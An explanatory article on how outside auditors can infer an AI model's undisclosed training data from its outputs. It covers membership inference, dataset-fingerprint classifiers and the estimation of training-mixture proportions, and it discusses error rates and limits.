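# Auditing undisclosed training data through stylistic traces in model outputs

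## What do developers say about their training data, and what can an outsider observe?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of existing text, which shapes the model's knowledge, style and errors. Developers seldom publish this text or even a full list of its sources, so researchers have developed ways to infer the training data from the finished model, often using only its answers.

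Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) states that the company trained its new reasoning model "without distillation from third-party models", meaning that it did not train the model on text generated by a competitor's model. An outside auditor cannot inspect the training set to check this, but can prompt the model and judge whether anything in its replies is evidence for or against the claim.

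### How training text shapes a model's own text

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The list for MAI-Thinking-1 has 200,019 entries. At each step the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. During pretraining, the long first stage, the developer runs the corpus through the model and keeps adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training pushes down the quantity

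$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where each term $\log p$ is the log-probability of one token given the tokens before it. Microsoft AI did this over 30 trillion tokens, then over another 3.55 trillion in a "mid-training" phase weighted towards science, mathematics and code. The product of this stage is a base model. It continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

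Developers choose, filter, deduplicate and weight their training text, a process called data curation that removes a great deal of it. Microsoft's filters cut its crawl from about 1.2 trillion web pages to 794 billion, a reduction of roughly a third. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted these figures from the appendix to Microsoft's report. The company also scored pages with an in-house detector of AI-written text and dropped whole domains that had a lot of it. Two developers who start from the same web can easily end up with rather different corpora.

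Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists the two usual methods, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person or an automatic grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training changes a model's style considerably. This makes auditing harder, because almost everyone who uses a commercial model can observe traces of its pretraining data only in outputs that post-training has already altered.

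Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher can be the developer's own earlier or more specialised model, so Microsoft AI is consistent when it reports using "self distillation" and rules out distillation from third parties in the same document.

Why should any of this leave marks that a reader can find? The sum above is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities equal the actual frequencies in the corpus. If a certain phrase precedes a comma 30% of the time in the training text, the best available prediction is 30%, and a model that samples from its own predictions will then write a comma there about 30% of the time. The same goes for habits of heading and spelling, and for the way a forum answer opens. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, put this in a form that is useful for auditing. They treat the corpus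 as a mixture of sources,

$$p_\alpha(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, p_i(x)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of source $i$ and $p_i$ describes what text from that source looks like. They then assume that the model's output is a mixture of the same $p_i$, with shares $\pi_i$ that may differ from $\alpha_i$. In plain words, code from the model looks like the code it trained on, even if the model writes code more or less often than its share of the training data would suggest. The shares can drift because the model fits its corpus imperfectly or because of the settings used in sampling, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that prompts and post-training distort the output further. They use neutral prompts to limit the damage. The assumption is an approximation, and a good deal of what an auditor can infer from style depends on how well it holds.

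### What the developers' statements contain

Current disclosures about frontier models are short. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training data in one sentence, which says that OpenAI trained the model on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, "including to reduce personal information". The July 2026 card for the previous generation, GPT-5.6, had a longer statement that distinguished public internet data from data OpenAI gets through partners and data that users, trainers and researchers provide. Elsewhere in the Astra card, OpenAI credits part of the model's improved alignment to "the composition of our pre-training data".

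Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web data, public and private datasets, and "synthetic data generated by other models", without naming those models. xAI lists "publicly available data, data produced by third-parties, and data generated internally", which could describe nearly any corpus. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers the reader to an earlier model for the training dataset of the August 2026 model.

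European rules have led developers to disclose somewhat more. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the top band on the form. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large open archive of web pages. It also lists the models OpenAI used to generate synthetic data: GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed "internal and third-party models". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, reports the same top band and names Common Crawl and the platforms GitHub and HuggingFace. It describes the synthetic-data generators only by type, for instance "large language models". Neither company states what share of its training data came from any source.

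Microsoft's statement is one of the more detailed exclusion claims, which are statements that some kind of content was kept out. Microsoft AI writes that it used no synthetic data from language models in pretraining, and that it made "an effort to avoid and remove AI-generated content" in what it collected. The first claim is categorical, but the second describes only an effort, and some AI-written text from the web will have survived it. Finding a rival chatbot's characteristic phrases in the model's outputs therefore doesn't refute Microsoft's statement, because the phrases could have come from ordinary web pages.

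Microsoft's announcement of the same release described the data as "clean and commercially licensed", but the appendix shows that it included the crawl. Willison at first wondered whether the company had trained a useful coding model without an unlicensed copy of the web. After reading the appendix, he wrote that the model has "the same licensing problems" as other major ones.

Developers' claims about hazardous content in their training data tend to be even less detailed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) attributes the model's refusals on biological and chemical weapons in part to "pretraining data filtering". The section on chemical and biological mitigations in Meta's longer safety report on the model covers refusals, resistance to jailbreaks and the monitoring of users, but does not describe the data filter. The most explicit claim of this kind is in OpenAI's August 2025 model card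 for gpt-oss, a pair of models with downloadable weights. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. EleutherAI, a research group that trained its own models on filtered data, complains in its post *Deep Ignorance* that no provider making such claims describes its filtering method or how much data it removed. A researcher quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) said of the big companies and this kind of filtering, "who knows if they do it".

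### Levels of access

How much of this an auditor can check depends first on what the developer lets the auditor see.

| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Replies to prompts of the auditor's choosing | Style, vocabulary and topic frequencies; whether the model can complete or reproduce a given passage |
| Log-probabilities | The model's probability for each token, ideally in texts the auditor supplies | How predictable the model finds one document compared with similar ones |
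| Weights | The model itself | All of the above without rate limits, plus internal activations, gradients and the effects of further training |
| Training data | The corpus, or a way to search it | Whether a text is there, and how much each source contributes |

The biggest practical gap is between the top two rows. Many tests of whether a model trained on a particular text compare log-probabilities, on the assumption that a model assigns higher probabilities to familiar text. Luo and colleagues note that such tests often need confidence scores, logits (the raw numbers behind the probabilities) or carefully matched reference texts. Many commercial services withhold the scores and logits, so outsiders usually have text-only access, which the technical literature also calls "strict black-box".

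An outsider who can see only a model's text outputs can still gather some evidence about its training data. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as GPT-4 without access to weights or token probabilities. The method finds passages containing high-surprisal tokens, which are hard to guess from the surrounding words, and checks whether the model can restore them. A model that supplies the correct name of a minor character's horse, for example, was probably trained on the book or on something that quotes it. The method detects only memorised text, and a model can train on a document without memorising it, so a failure to restore the tokens is weak evidence that the document was absent from the training data.

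### Four different questions

"What was this model trained on?" runs together several questions, and evidence that settles one of them can be nearly useless for another.

An auditor may want to know which sources went into the training data and in what shares. The auditor needs a large sample of the model's text, a way to sort it by source, and a correction for sorting errors. Luo and colleagues argue that testing documents one by one and adding up the results fails, because small errors accumulate over millions of texts and the tests work better on some kinds of text than on others. Code, for instance, may be easier to detect than prose, and would then look like a larger part of the corpus than it was.

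To show that a developer trained a model on another model's outputs, an auditor has to show that the suspect model resembles one candidate teacher more than the others. It must also resemble that teacher more than a model would if its only exposure to chatbot text came from the web. Sometimes the developer has already disclosed the practice. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges synthetic data from third-party models, though it remains unclear which models were used and how much of their data.

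Authors and publishers usually want to know whether a developer used a particular text or dataset. Membership inference tests for a single text, and dataset inference tests for a whole collection. Both need a baseline. An auditor who finds that a model predicts a novel unusually well can conclude little without knowing how well it predicts similar novels that were certainly not in its training data.

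A developer's claim to have excluded certain content from its training data is very hard for an outsider to confirm, because it covers the entire corpus. A single well-established trace of that content can refute a categorical claim. If a hundred probes turn up nothing, the content may have been absent, but an auditor would get the same result if the model had trained on it without retaining it, or if post-training had taught the model to decline such questions.

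### Reading a test's error rates

Whatever the question, the auditor gets a score for each text and must choose a cutoff. The terms below come from membership tests, where a member is a text that was in the training data and a non-member is one that was not.

The AUC is the chance that a test gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Suppose three members score 9, 6 and 3, and three non-members score 7, 2 and 1. Of the nine possible pairs, the member scores higher in seven, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

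AUC summarises performance across the whole range of scores, but an auditor who is about to accuse someone cares mainly about the highest scores. The true-positive rate at 5% false positives measures performance there. The auditor sets the threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of known non-members, then counts what fraction of members it flags. Two tests with the same AUC can differ a lot on this measure. A test that recognises a fifth of all members with certainty and guesses on the rest has an AUC of 0.6 and identifies 24% of members at 5% false positives. A test that raises every member's score slightly, so that the scores of members and non-members form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, can also have an AUC of 0.6 but identifies only about 10% of members at the same false-positive rate.

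The chance that a flagged text was in the training data depends on the share of tested texts that are members, as well as on the test's true and false positive rates. Suppose a test flags 42% of members and 5% of non-members, and an auditor runs it on 1,000 texts, of which 100 are members. It flags 42 of the 100 members and 45 of the 900 non-members, so fewer than half of the 87 flags are correct.

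In general, if a fraction $m$ of the texts are members, the chance that a flag is correct is

$$\frac{0.42\,m}{0.42\,m + 0.05\,(1-m)}$$

If 500 of the 1,000 texts are members, 89% of the flags are correct. If only 10 are members, about 8% are correct, with roughly four correct flags and fifty false ones. A flag is equally likely to be right or wrong when about 11% of the texts are members, so an auditor who has no idea how many are members cannot tell whether a given flag is more likely right than wrong.

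The total number of flags is more informative than any single flag. If none of the 1,000 texts had been in the training data, the auditor should expect about 50 flags, give or take about 7, provided that the 5% false-positive rate holds for texts of this kind and the errors are independent. A count of 87 is far outside that range. It would be good evidence that the developer used some of the texts, but the auditor still couldn't tell the 42 correct flags from the 45 false ones.

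## Does the way a dataset was filtered leave a recognisable style in a model's text?

Many developers start from the same public web crawl, so an auditor can recognise a corpus by its style only if the way its pages were chosen and cleaned leaves a distinctive mark. Computer vision researchers had earlier developed a test for such marks. They trained a program to guess which dataset an item came from and checked whether it did better than chance.

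In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to identify which of twelve image collections a picture came from, using 1,000 images from each. It was right for 39% of unseen images, against 8% by guessing. Some of this accuracy came from subject matter, since certain collections held street scenes and others single objects. So they repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, and the classifier still scored 61%, against 20% by chance. One dataset had many cars seen from the side, and another had many racing cars.

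Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment on huge image datasets whose makers had aimed for variety. A modern neural network identified which of three datasets an image came from with 84.7% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. As a control, they split a single dataset at random into several pretend datasets. The network could tell these apart only by memorising individual images, and with enough images it could no longer learn to do so. A high score on unseen items therefore reflects a real difference between the collections.

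A classifier can tell datasets apart without showing how they differ. People did poorly on Liu and He's task of identifying which dataset an image came from (45.4%), while a tiny network with only 7,000 adjustable parameters reached 72.4%. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found this odd for a task that supposedly required understanding the pictures. They traced much of the success to image size. The datasets held originals of different resolutions, and shrinking them to a common size left faint traces that a network could detect. When they grouped the images by content instead, accuracy dropped to nearly chance. A text classifier could likewise succeed by detecting how the pages were processed.

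### Seven filtered versions of one crawl

Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, extended the experiment to language models. They used seven open pretraining datasets derived from Common Crawl. The makers of each dataset had extracted text from web pages, discarded some pages by simple rules (wrong language, too short, full of curly brackets and so probably code) and removed duplicates. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb had little or no further filtering. The makers of DolmaCC and RedPajama-V2 also dropped the pages least like Wikipedia. The makers of DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu applied trained quality filters, which in FineWeb-Edu's case selected educational text.

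The classifier began as a small language model with 160 million parameters. Mansour and Heckel removed its last layer, which scores every token on the list as a possible next token, and put in one that scores each candidate dataset. They then trained it on 160 million tokens from each dataset, together with the right answers. For a text from dataset $d$, training pushes down

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(d \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

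where $q$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct dataset after reading the first $t$ tokens. This closely resembles the sum that trains a language model, except that the classifier predicts the source of the text at every step instead of its next token. It has to commit itself after one token, after two, and so on, so it learns to judge short openings as well as long passages. In testing it reads a whole text, up to 2,048 tokens, and names the dataset with the highest score.

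On unseen texts from C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, the classifier was right 74.8% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. With DolmaCC and RedPajama-V2 added, it was right 60.7% of the time, against 20% by chance. In tests on pairs of datasets, it separated C4 from DolmaCC only 69.4% of the time, but DCLM-Baseline from any other dataset at least 97% of the time. These figures probably understate how much the datasets differ. In a version of the first test with less training data, a classifier built on an 8-billion-parameter model reached 82%, compared with 73% for the small classifier.

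People find the differences hard to see. Two machine-learning researchers read several examples from C4 and FineWeb, then sorted 50 new texts from each by dataset. They averaged 63% accuracy, while the classifier scored 88% on the same pair of datasets. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the classifier had trained on 160 million tokens from each dataset and the researchers had seen only a handful of texts.

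Accuracy also rises with the amount of text. When Mansour and Heckel joined several texts from one dataset into a passage of 2,048 tokens, three-way accuracy rose to 95.2%. That is about ten points higher than for single texts of nearly the same length, presumably because several pages contain more evidence of a filter than one long page does. An auditor can usually generate as many texts from a model as the budget allows, so the accuracy for a single text understates what an audit could achieve.

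No amount of training would let a classifier reliably tell some datasets apart. Suppose two datasets draw on the same two sources, and the first takes 70% of its pages from source A while the second takes 30%. The best strategy is to assign every page from A to the first dataset and every other page to the second, which is right only 70% of the time. Mansour and Heckel acknowledge this as a basic limitation of the method.

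### What the classifier recognises

In this literature, a fingerprint is any statistical regularity in format, vocabulary or content that a classifier can use to identify where a text came from. To find out which regularities mattered, Mansour and Heckel altered the texts of C4 and FineWeb in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version. They used the language model GPT-4o-mini for the rewriting. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in every test.

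| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original texts | 87.4% |
| Texts rewritten sentence by sentence, with the format kept | 83.2% |
| Texts rewritten with only length and content to be kept | 79.5% |
| Texts rewritten with line breaks, lists and other formatting discouraged | 66.0% |
| Original wording, with line breaks, list markers and extra spaces removed | 72.4% |
| Word counts only, with no order or layout | 63.5% |

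Format strongly affects the classifier's accuracy. Removing line breaks and list markers without changing the sentences lowered it by 15 points, while rewriting the text with the gentlest prompt lowered it by only four. Mansour and Heckel infer that the classifier doesn't rely heavily on exact wording. That seems right, but the rewriting is a weaker test than it sounds, because in the example they print, that prompt replaced only a few words in each sentence.

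The third prompt is harder to interpret. It brought accuracy below the level reached by stripping the format alone, so it must have removed something else too. It also shortened the texts, more so in FineWeb, so the gap in average length between the two datasets shrank from 196 tokens to 118. These changes in length could explain some of the fall in accuracy from 79.5% to 66.0%, because shorter texts are harder to classify and length may itself have been a clue.

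Vocabulary carries some information, since word counts alone beat chance by about 13 points. But it is hard to separate from content. A page that often contains "shipping" and "discount" is probably an advertisement, and advertisements also tend to have bulleted lists. Because the cues overlap, the drops in the table can't be added up to work out each cue's share of the fingerprint.

To compare content more directly, Mansour and Heckel had GPT-4o-mini sort samples from all seven datasets into thirteen themes. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb had similar profiles, with more advertising than the other four. Broad subject matter therefore can't explain much of the 87.4% for C4 and FineWeb. It probably explains a good deal of the result for FineWeb-Edu, which has a lot of material on science and education.

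DCLM-Baseline's near-perfect scores are largely due to resiliparse, the program used to extract its text from web pages, which very often inserts blank lines between sentences. These blank lines are the textual counterpart of the resized images. An auditor who recognises DCLM-Baseline by them has good evidence about the extraction program but much weaker evidence about which pages the corpus contained, since another developer could run the same program on different pages.

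### From the dataset to the model

Mansour and Heckel then tested the classifier on text generated by three base models with published training data: Falcon-7B (trained on RefinedWeb), DCLM-7B (DCLM-Baseline) and FineWeb-Edu-1.8B (FineWeb-Edu). They had trained the classifier on the three datasets but not on any model output. It assigned 89.15% of the generated texts to the right dataset, compared with 89.76% of unseen texts from the datasets themselves, so training and generation had preserved almost all of what it relied on.

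That average covers equal numbers of texts from each model, so even if all the errors had fallen on a single model, the classifier would still have assigned about two thirds of that model's texts correctly. An auditor who generated a few hundred texts from any of the three models and took the classifier's most frequent answer would almost certainly have named the right dataset.

A base model generates text by continuing a prompt, but a long prompt would impose its own subject and style. Mansour and Heckel therefore prompted each model with a single token, drawn at random from the tokens that open documents in its training data. A large collection of the resulting texts approximates the distribution the model learned from its whole corpus. An outside auditor can't copy this exactly, because drawing the first token in the right proportions requires the training data. The difference is probably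 small, since the prompt is only one token.

The method fails with chat assistants for a different reason. A chat service wraps whatever the user types in a template that marks it as a message, and post-training has taught the model to answer messages. When Mansour and Heckel sent single tokens to assistants, they got replies like "Hello, how can I help you?". *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) reports the same problem with the prompt "Let's think step by step". Inside the template, models often asked what the user wanted to think through. Anyone with downloadable weights can leave the template out, but customers of a commercial service usually can't. For the commercial assistants, Mansour and Heckel instead used ordinary instructions and compared the models with one another, which bears more on distillation than on pretraining data.

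### Models also differ for reasons unrelated to data

When Mansour and Heckel trained a new classifier on the three models' outputs, it told the models apart 95.6% of the time, compared with 89.76% for the three original datasets. They suggest that each model adds fingerprints of its own. If so, that is another reason it matters that the earlier classifier had trained only on original data.

In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) tested whether models trained on the same data can still be told apart by their outputs. They trained three models of different sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, and a classifier trained on the outputs identified the right model 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. They then trained three models of equal size that differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the order of the training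 data. Classification accuracy was still 46.1%.

For comparison, a classifier reached 85.0% accuracy at identifying which of six public base models with different training data wrote a text, where chance is 16.7%. Data probably accounts for most of the difference between public models, though these six also differed in architecture and training settings. In longer runs of up to a trillion tokens, the effects of starting weights and data order shrank as training went on, so they may be smaller still in commercial models. Even so, an auditor who finds that two models write differently can't conclude that their developers used different data. This objection doesn't apply to Mansour and Heckel's main result, because a classifier that has never seen a model's output can't have learned that model's quirks.

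### How far the result extends

Mansour and Heckel's test favoured the method because the classifier had samples of every candidate dataset and the right answer was always among them. If an auditor ran the classifier on a model trained on a private crawl, it would still label the text as RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline or FineWeb-Edu, because those are the only labels it can assign. Auditors of commercial models usually face this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic name Common Crawl in their public summaries, but they trained on their own filtered versions, and outsiders have no samples of these.

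The candidate datasets were also easy to tell apart, since DCLM-Baseline has distinctive blank lines and FineWeb-Edu has many school subjects. Mansour and Heckel report no equivalent test with models trained on C4 and FineWeb, which differ more subtly. Each of the three models tested had one main data source. A commercial corpus mixes many sources, so an auditor has to estimate the share of each, which Luo and colleagues attempted on base models of up to 65 billion parameters.

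A study of many more models suggests that style carries over less well. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) generated between 5,000 and 10,000 texts from each of 92 base models, prompting them only with the marker that opens a document. For the models trained on three open corpora, they checked whether features of the output correlated with features of the training data, on a scale where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

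| Feature | Correlation between training data and output |
|---|---|
| Share of web text | 0.92 |
| Share of reference text | 0.83 |
| Share of academic text | 0.82 |
| Share of code | 0.68 |
| Share of books | 0.37 |
| Frequency of conjunctions | 0.69 |
| Frequency of question words | 0.55 |
| Frequency of numbers | 0.45 |
| Frequency of imperative verbs | 0.44 |
| Length of text | 0.21 |

Most kinds of content carried over better than the simple features of style, and the figure for length is too low to distinguish from chance. These correlations are fairly rough, since three corpora provide only three values of each feature to compare the models with. They are consistent with the 89%, because Mansour and Heckel's classifier combines many small cues within each text, and averaging over thousands of texts discards nearly all of them. But they give reason to be wary of audits that depend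 on one hand-picked marker, such as how often a model writes numbers.

Post-training can weaken the fingerprint a dataset leaves. Mansour and Heckel tested two fine-tuned models, Falcon-7B-Instruct and DCLM-7B-IT, with a classifier that distinguishes RefinedWeb from DCLM-Baseline. Its accuracy was 99.0% on the original data, 97.4% on text from the base models and 89.1% on text from the fine-tuned ones. The fingerprint survived, but the error rate roughly quadrupled between the base and fine-tuned versions, even for a dataset that is unusually easy to recognise. Commercial assistants also go through extensive reinforcement learning, which could well weaken the fingerprint more.

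In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) show that post-training can shift a model's writing far from ordinary human text. They had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings at similar lengths. For every word in each text, they then found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in a large collection of public text from before 2023. In all five genres tested, the human originals had the longest matches on average, followed by the base models and then the post-trained models. Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations but only 9.2% of those from base models. A classifier trained on web datasets would therefore have to find its cues in text that differs greatly from web text.

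Some of the most familiar marks of chatbot prose may reflect post-training more than the corpus. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues this for the em dash, which some developers' models use freely and others' hardly at all. It reasons that if the habit came from the training data alone, models trained on similar corpora should share it. The weakness of this argument is that outsiders don't know how similar the corpora are. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*. They could distinguish the outputs of models made from the same base model by LoRA, a low-compute form of further training that adjusts a small set of added weights. Those models shared all their pretraining data, so the differences must have come from what happened afterwards.

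Kwon and Zou tested the largest models. They sampled sixteen open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, leaving out the chat template and using short neutral openings such as "Actually,". The output differed markedly between model families. OpenAI's gpt-oss models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time. Llama models leaned towards literature, DeepSeek produced more religious text than the others, and Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen's developers trained it on a lot of exam material. That is a reasonable guess, but they had no corpus to check it against, and post-training could have produced the same habit.

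Kwon and Zou's results also show that an auditor can infer little from how rarely a subject comes up. Fewer than 0.2% of the gpt-oss texts were about law, the lowest share of any family, yet they note that these models don't necessarily do worse than the others on legal benchmarks.

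## Can the proportions of a training mixture be estimated from generated text?

A training mixture is the share of training data that comes from each source or domain, such as web pages, code and books. OpenAI and Anthropic leave these shares out of their public summaries. The simplest way to estimate them is to generate many texts from the model, label each with a classifier and count the labels. If 10% of the texts are code, the auditor guesses that about 10% of the training data was code.

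### Counting labels

Mansour and Heckel estimated training proportions from the generated text of two models trained on SlimPajama, an open dataset with seven sources: arXiv papers, books, GitHub code, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, Common Crawl and C4. One model was trained on all seven sources, and the other only on books, GitHub, Common Crawl and Wikipedia. They prompted each model with single random tokens, collected 2,048 texts and labelled them by source with a classifier trained on the original data. For most sources, the share of generated texts was close to the source's true share of the training data.

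They then ran the seven-way classifier on texts from the four-source model to test whether it would detect sources that were not in that model's training data. It labelled almost none of the texts as arXiv or Stack Exchange, but it labelled some as C4, which was also absent from the training data. The mistake is understandable because C4 derives from Common Crawl, but an auditor who trusted the count would have wrongly concluded that the developer used C4.

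Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to freely generated text, with GPT-4o-mini as the classifier. A human annotator agreed with its labels on 85.8% of 258 texts. The correlation of 0.92 between the shares of web text in the training data and in the output is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the estimated percentages are right. If three corpora were 40%, 60% and 80% web text and the models' outputs were 20%, 30% and 40%, the correlation would be 1 and every estimate would be half the true value. Liu and colleagues used the estimates to help predict benchmark scores, where an error by a constant factor does little harm, but an auditor checking a stated percentage needs the estimate itself to be accurate.

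### Correcting the classifier's mistakes

A classifier that mistakes a tenth of web pages for code will overestimate the amount of code in a corpus that is mostly web pages. LLMSurgeon, the method of Luo and colleagues, measures such errors in advance and corrects the count for their average effect. It assumes that the code a model writes looks like the code it trained on, which statisticians call the label shift assumption.

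For each text $x$, the classifier returns a probability $f_j(x)$ that the text belongs to domain $j$. Luo and colleagues first run it on reference texts whose domains they know. For texts from domain $i$, the average probability that it gives to domain $j$ is

$$C_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_i}\,[f_j(x)]$$

and the table of these averages is the confusion matrix $C$. A perfect classifier would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They then generate texts from the model under audit and average the classifier's predictions over them, which gives a vector $\bar p$. If the output really is a mixture of the same domains with shares $\pi_i$, then each domain contributes its own row of $C$ in proportion to its share:

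$$\bar p_j \approx \sum_i \pi_i\, C_{ij}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \bar p \approx C^\top \pi$$

The auditor knows $\bar p$ and $C$ and wants $\pi$. Because of sampling noise, there may be no set of valid shares that satisfies the equation exactly, so the method takes the closest one:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\, \lVert C^\top \pi - \bar p \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } \pi_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \pi_i = 1$$

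Suppose there are only two domains, web and code. On web pages the classifier gives 0.9 to web and 0.1 to code, and on code it gives 0.2 to web and 0.8 to code. Averaged over the model's texts, its prediction for web is 69%. If the true share of web text is $\pi$, then

$$0.9\,\pi + 0.2\,(1-\pi) = 0.69$$

so $0.7\,\pi = 0.49$ and $\pi = 0.70$. The raw figure was already nearly right here, because the two kinds of mistake almost cancel. An error of one point in the observation would move the estimate by about 1.4 points.

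Now suppose that the domains are hard to tell apart, with rows (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55). The observation becomes $0.45 + 0.10\,\pi$, so an error of one percentage point in the observation moves the estimate by ten points. Generating more texts reduces the sampling error, but not the error that arises if the model's text differs slightly from the reference text. If the true share is 50% and the classifier's value for the model's own texts from the first domain is 0.56 instead of 0.55, then even without sampling error the observation is 50.5% and the estimate is 55%.

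The calculation recovers $\pi$, the shares in the model's output, but an auditor wants $\alpha$, the shares in its training data. LLMSurgeon treats the two as equal. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, had proposed calculating $\alpha$ from $\pi$ with a "data mixing law", a formula that predicts a model's error on each domain from its training shares. Their derivation replaces the average of an exponential with the exponential of an average, which is not valid in general. They also had no values for the formula's coefficients, so in their test on 100,000 texts from the open model MAP-NEO 7B, they counted the texts in each domain instead.

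### What the accuracy figures mean

Luo and colleagues tested LLMSurgeon on eight open models with published mixtures. Their classifier was a small language model, DistilBERT, which they trained on 5,000 documents per domain. They score an estimate by its overlap with the published mixture,

$$1 - \tfrac12 \sum_k |\alpha_k - \hat\pi_k|$$

which is 100% for a perfect estimate and 0% when the two have no domain in common. With six broad domains, the overlap was 94.5% for OLMo-1B, 95.1% and 94.3% for the smaller and larger LLaMA-1 models, and 78.9% for Amber. With the 17 domains of the Pile, an older open corpus, it fell to between 62% and 66%. For StarCoder, a model trained on 87 programming languages, it was 30.4%. The estimate for StarCoder gave Python 27% of the data instead of 9%, and gave nothing to Java and JavaScript, which together made up almost 23%.

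To check that they had not tuned the method to these models, Luo and colleagues fixed all their choices on earlier OLMo releases and then applied it to OLMo-3, where the overlap was 86.4%.

Figures in the nineties sound impressive, but most large corpora consist mainly of web text, and anyone can guess that. The answer "all web" scores 81.1% on OLMo-1B without any look at the model. An auditor could do better by guessing that OLMo-1B has the same mixture as LLaMA-1, whose developers published theirs. In the order web, GitHub, Wikipedia, books, arXiv and Stack Exchange, the differences between the two mixtures add up to

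$$0.49 + 8.92 + 4.38 + 4.28 + 0.19 + 0.41 = 18.67$$

percentage points. Half of that is 9.3, so the guess scores 90.7%. The same calculation for the other models gives the following results.

| Model | LLMSurgeon | Guess: LLaMA-1's mixture | Guess: all web |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.5% | 90.7% | 81.1% |
| Amber | 78.9% | 81.2% | 68.5% |
| OLMo-2 | 89.2% | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| OLMo-3 | 86.4% | 89.2% | 76.9% |

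In three of the four rows, one of the two guesses beats LLMSurgeon. The comparison is a little unfair, because an auditor wouldn't know in advance which guess to use. The estimates also contain information that a fixed guess can't provide. LLMSurgeon ranked the four models correctly by their share of code, from Amber with the largest to OLMo-2 with the smallest, although it put Amber's share at 41.6% instead of 23.3%. It may therefore be more useful for comparing models than for measuring one.

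Luo and colleagues also trained small models on three mixtures of their own. The overlap was 87.5% for a mixture dominated by web text, where assigning an equal share to each of the seven sources would have scored 53.6%. It was 75.6% for a balanced mixture, where equal shares would have scored 82.9%, and 50.2% for one that was 70% books, where they would have scored 44.3%. The method was therefore much better than equal shares when web text dominated, worse when the mixture was balanced, and only slightly better when the mixture was mostly books. Auditors would most want an estimate for unusual mixtures like the last one.

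LLMSurgeon looks far better than other methods, but those methods barely work for this purpose. Luo and colleagues adapted eleven membership and dataset-usage tests by counting the documents each test flagged in each domain. Several scored about 35% on LLaMA-1, and most scored between 50% and 56% on the Pile models. Guessing an equal share for every domain scores 35.1% on LLaMA-1 and 52.3% on the Pile models. A test that flags roughly the same fraction of every domain will produce nearly equal shares whatever the model was trained on, so these results support the argument that adding up tests of single documents doesn't reveal a mixture.

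Nearly all of the accuracy comes from counting the classifier's labels, and the confusion matrix correction adds little. The correction raised the overlap from 92.8% to 94.5% for OLMo-1B and from 26.5% to 30.4% for StarCoder.

### The effect of prompts and categories

Luo and colleagues compared six styles of prompt and chose neutral ones, which gave the steadiest results. Expository prompts, which invite an explanation, cut the overlap for OLMo-1B from 94.5% to 22.7%, well below the 35.6% that assuming equal shares would give, but raised it for Amber from 78.9% to 91.5%. An auditor who didn't know the true mixtures could not have told which of these estimates to believe.

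The estimate depends as much on the list of categories. When Luo and colleagues treated C4 and Common Crawl as separate sources, the overlap fell from 95.1% to 42.4% for the smaller LLaMA-1 model and from 94.5% to 19.5% for OLMo-1B. The rows of the confusion matrix became nearly the same, as in the second example above. Luo and colleagues conclude that the two sources have the same underlying distribution and that a classifier cannot separate them.

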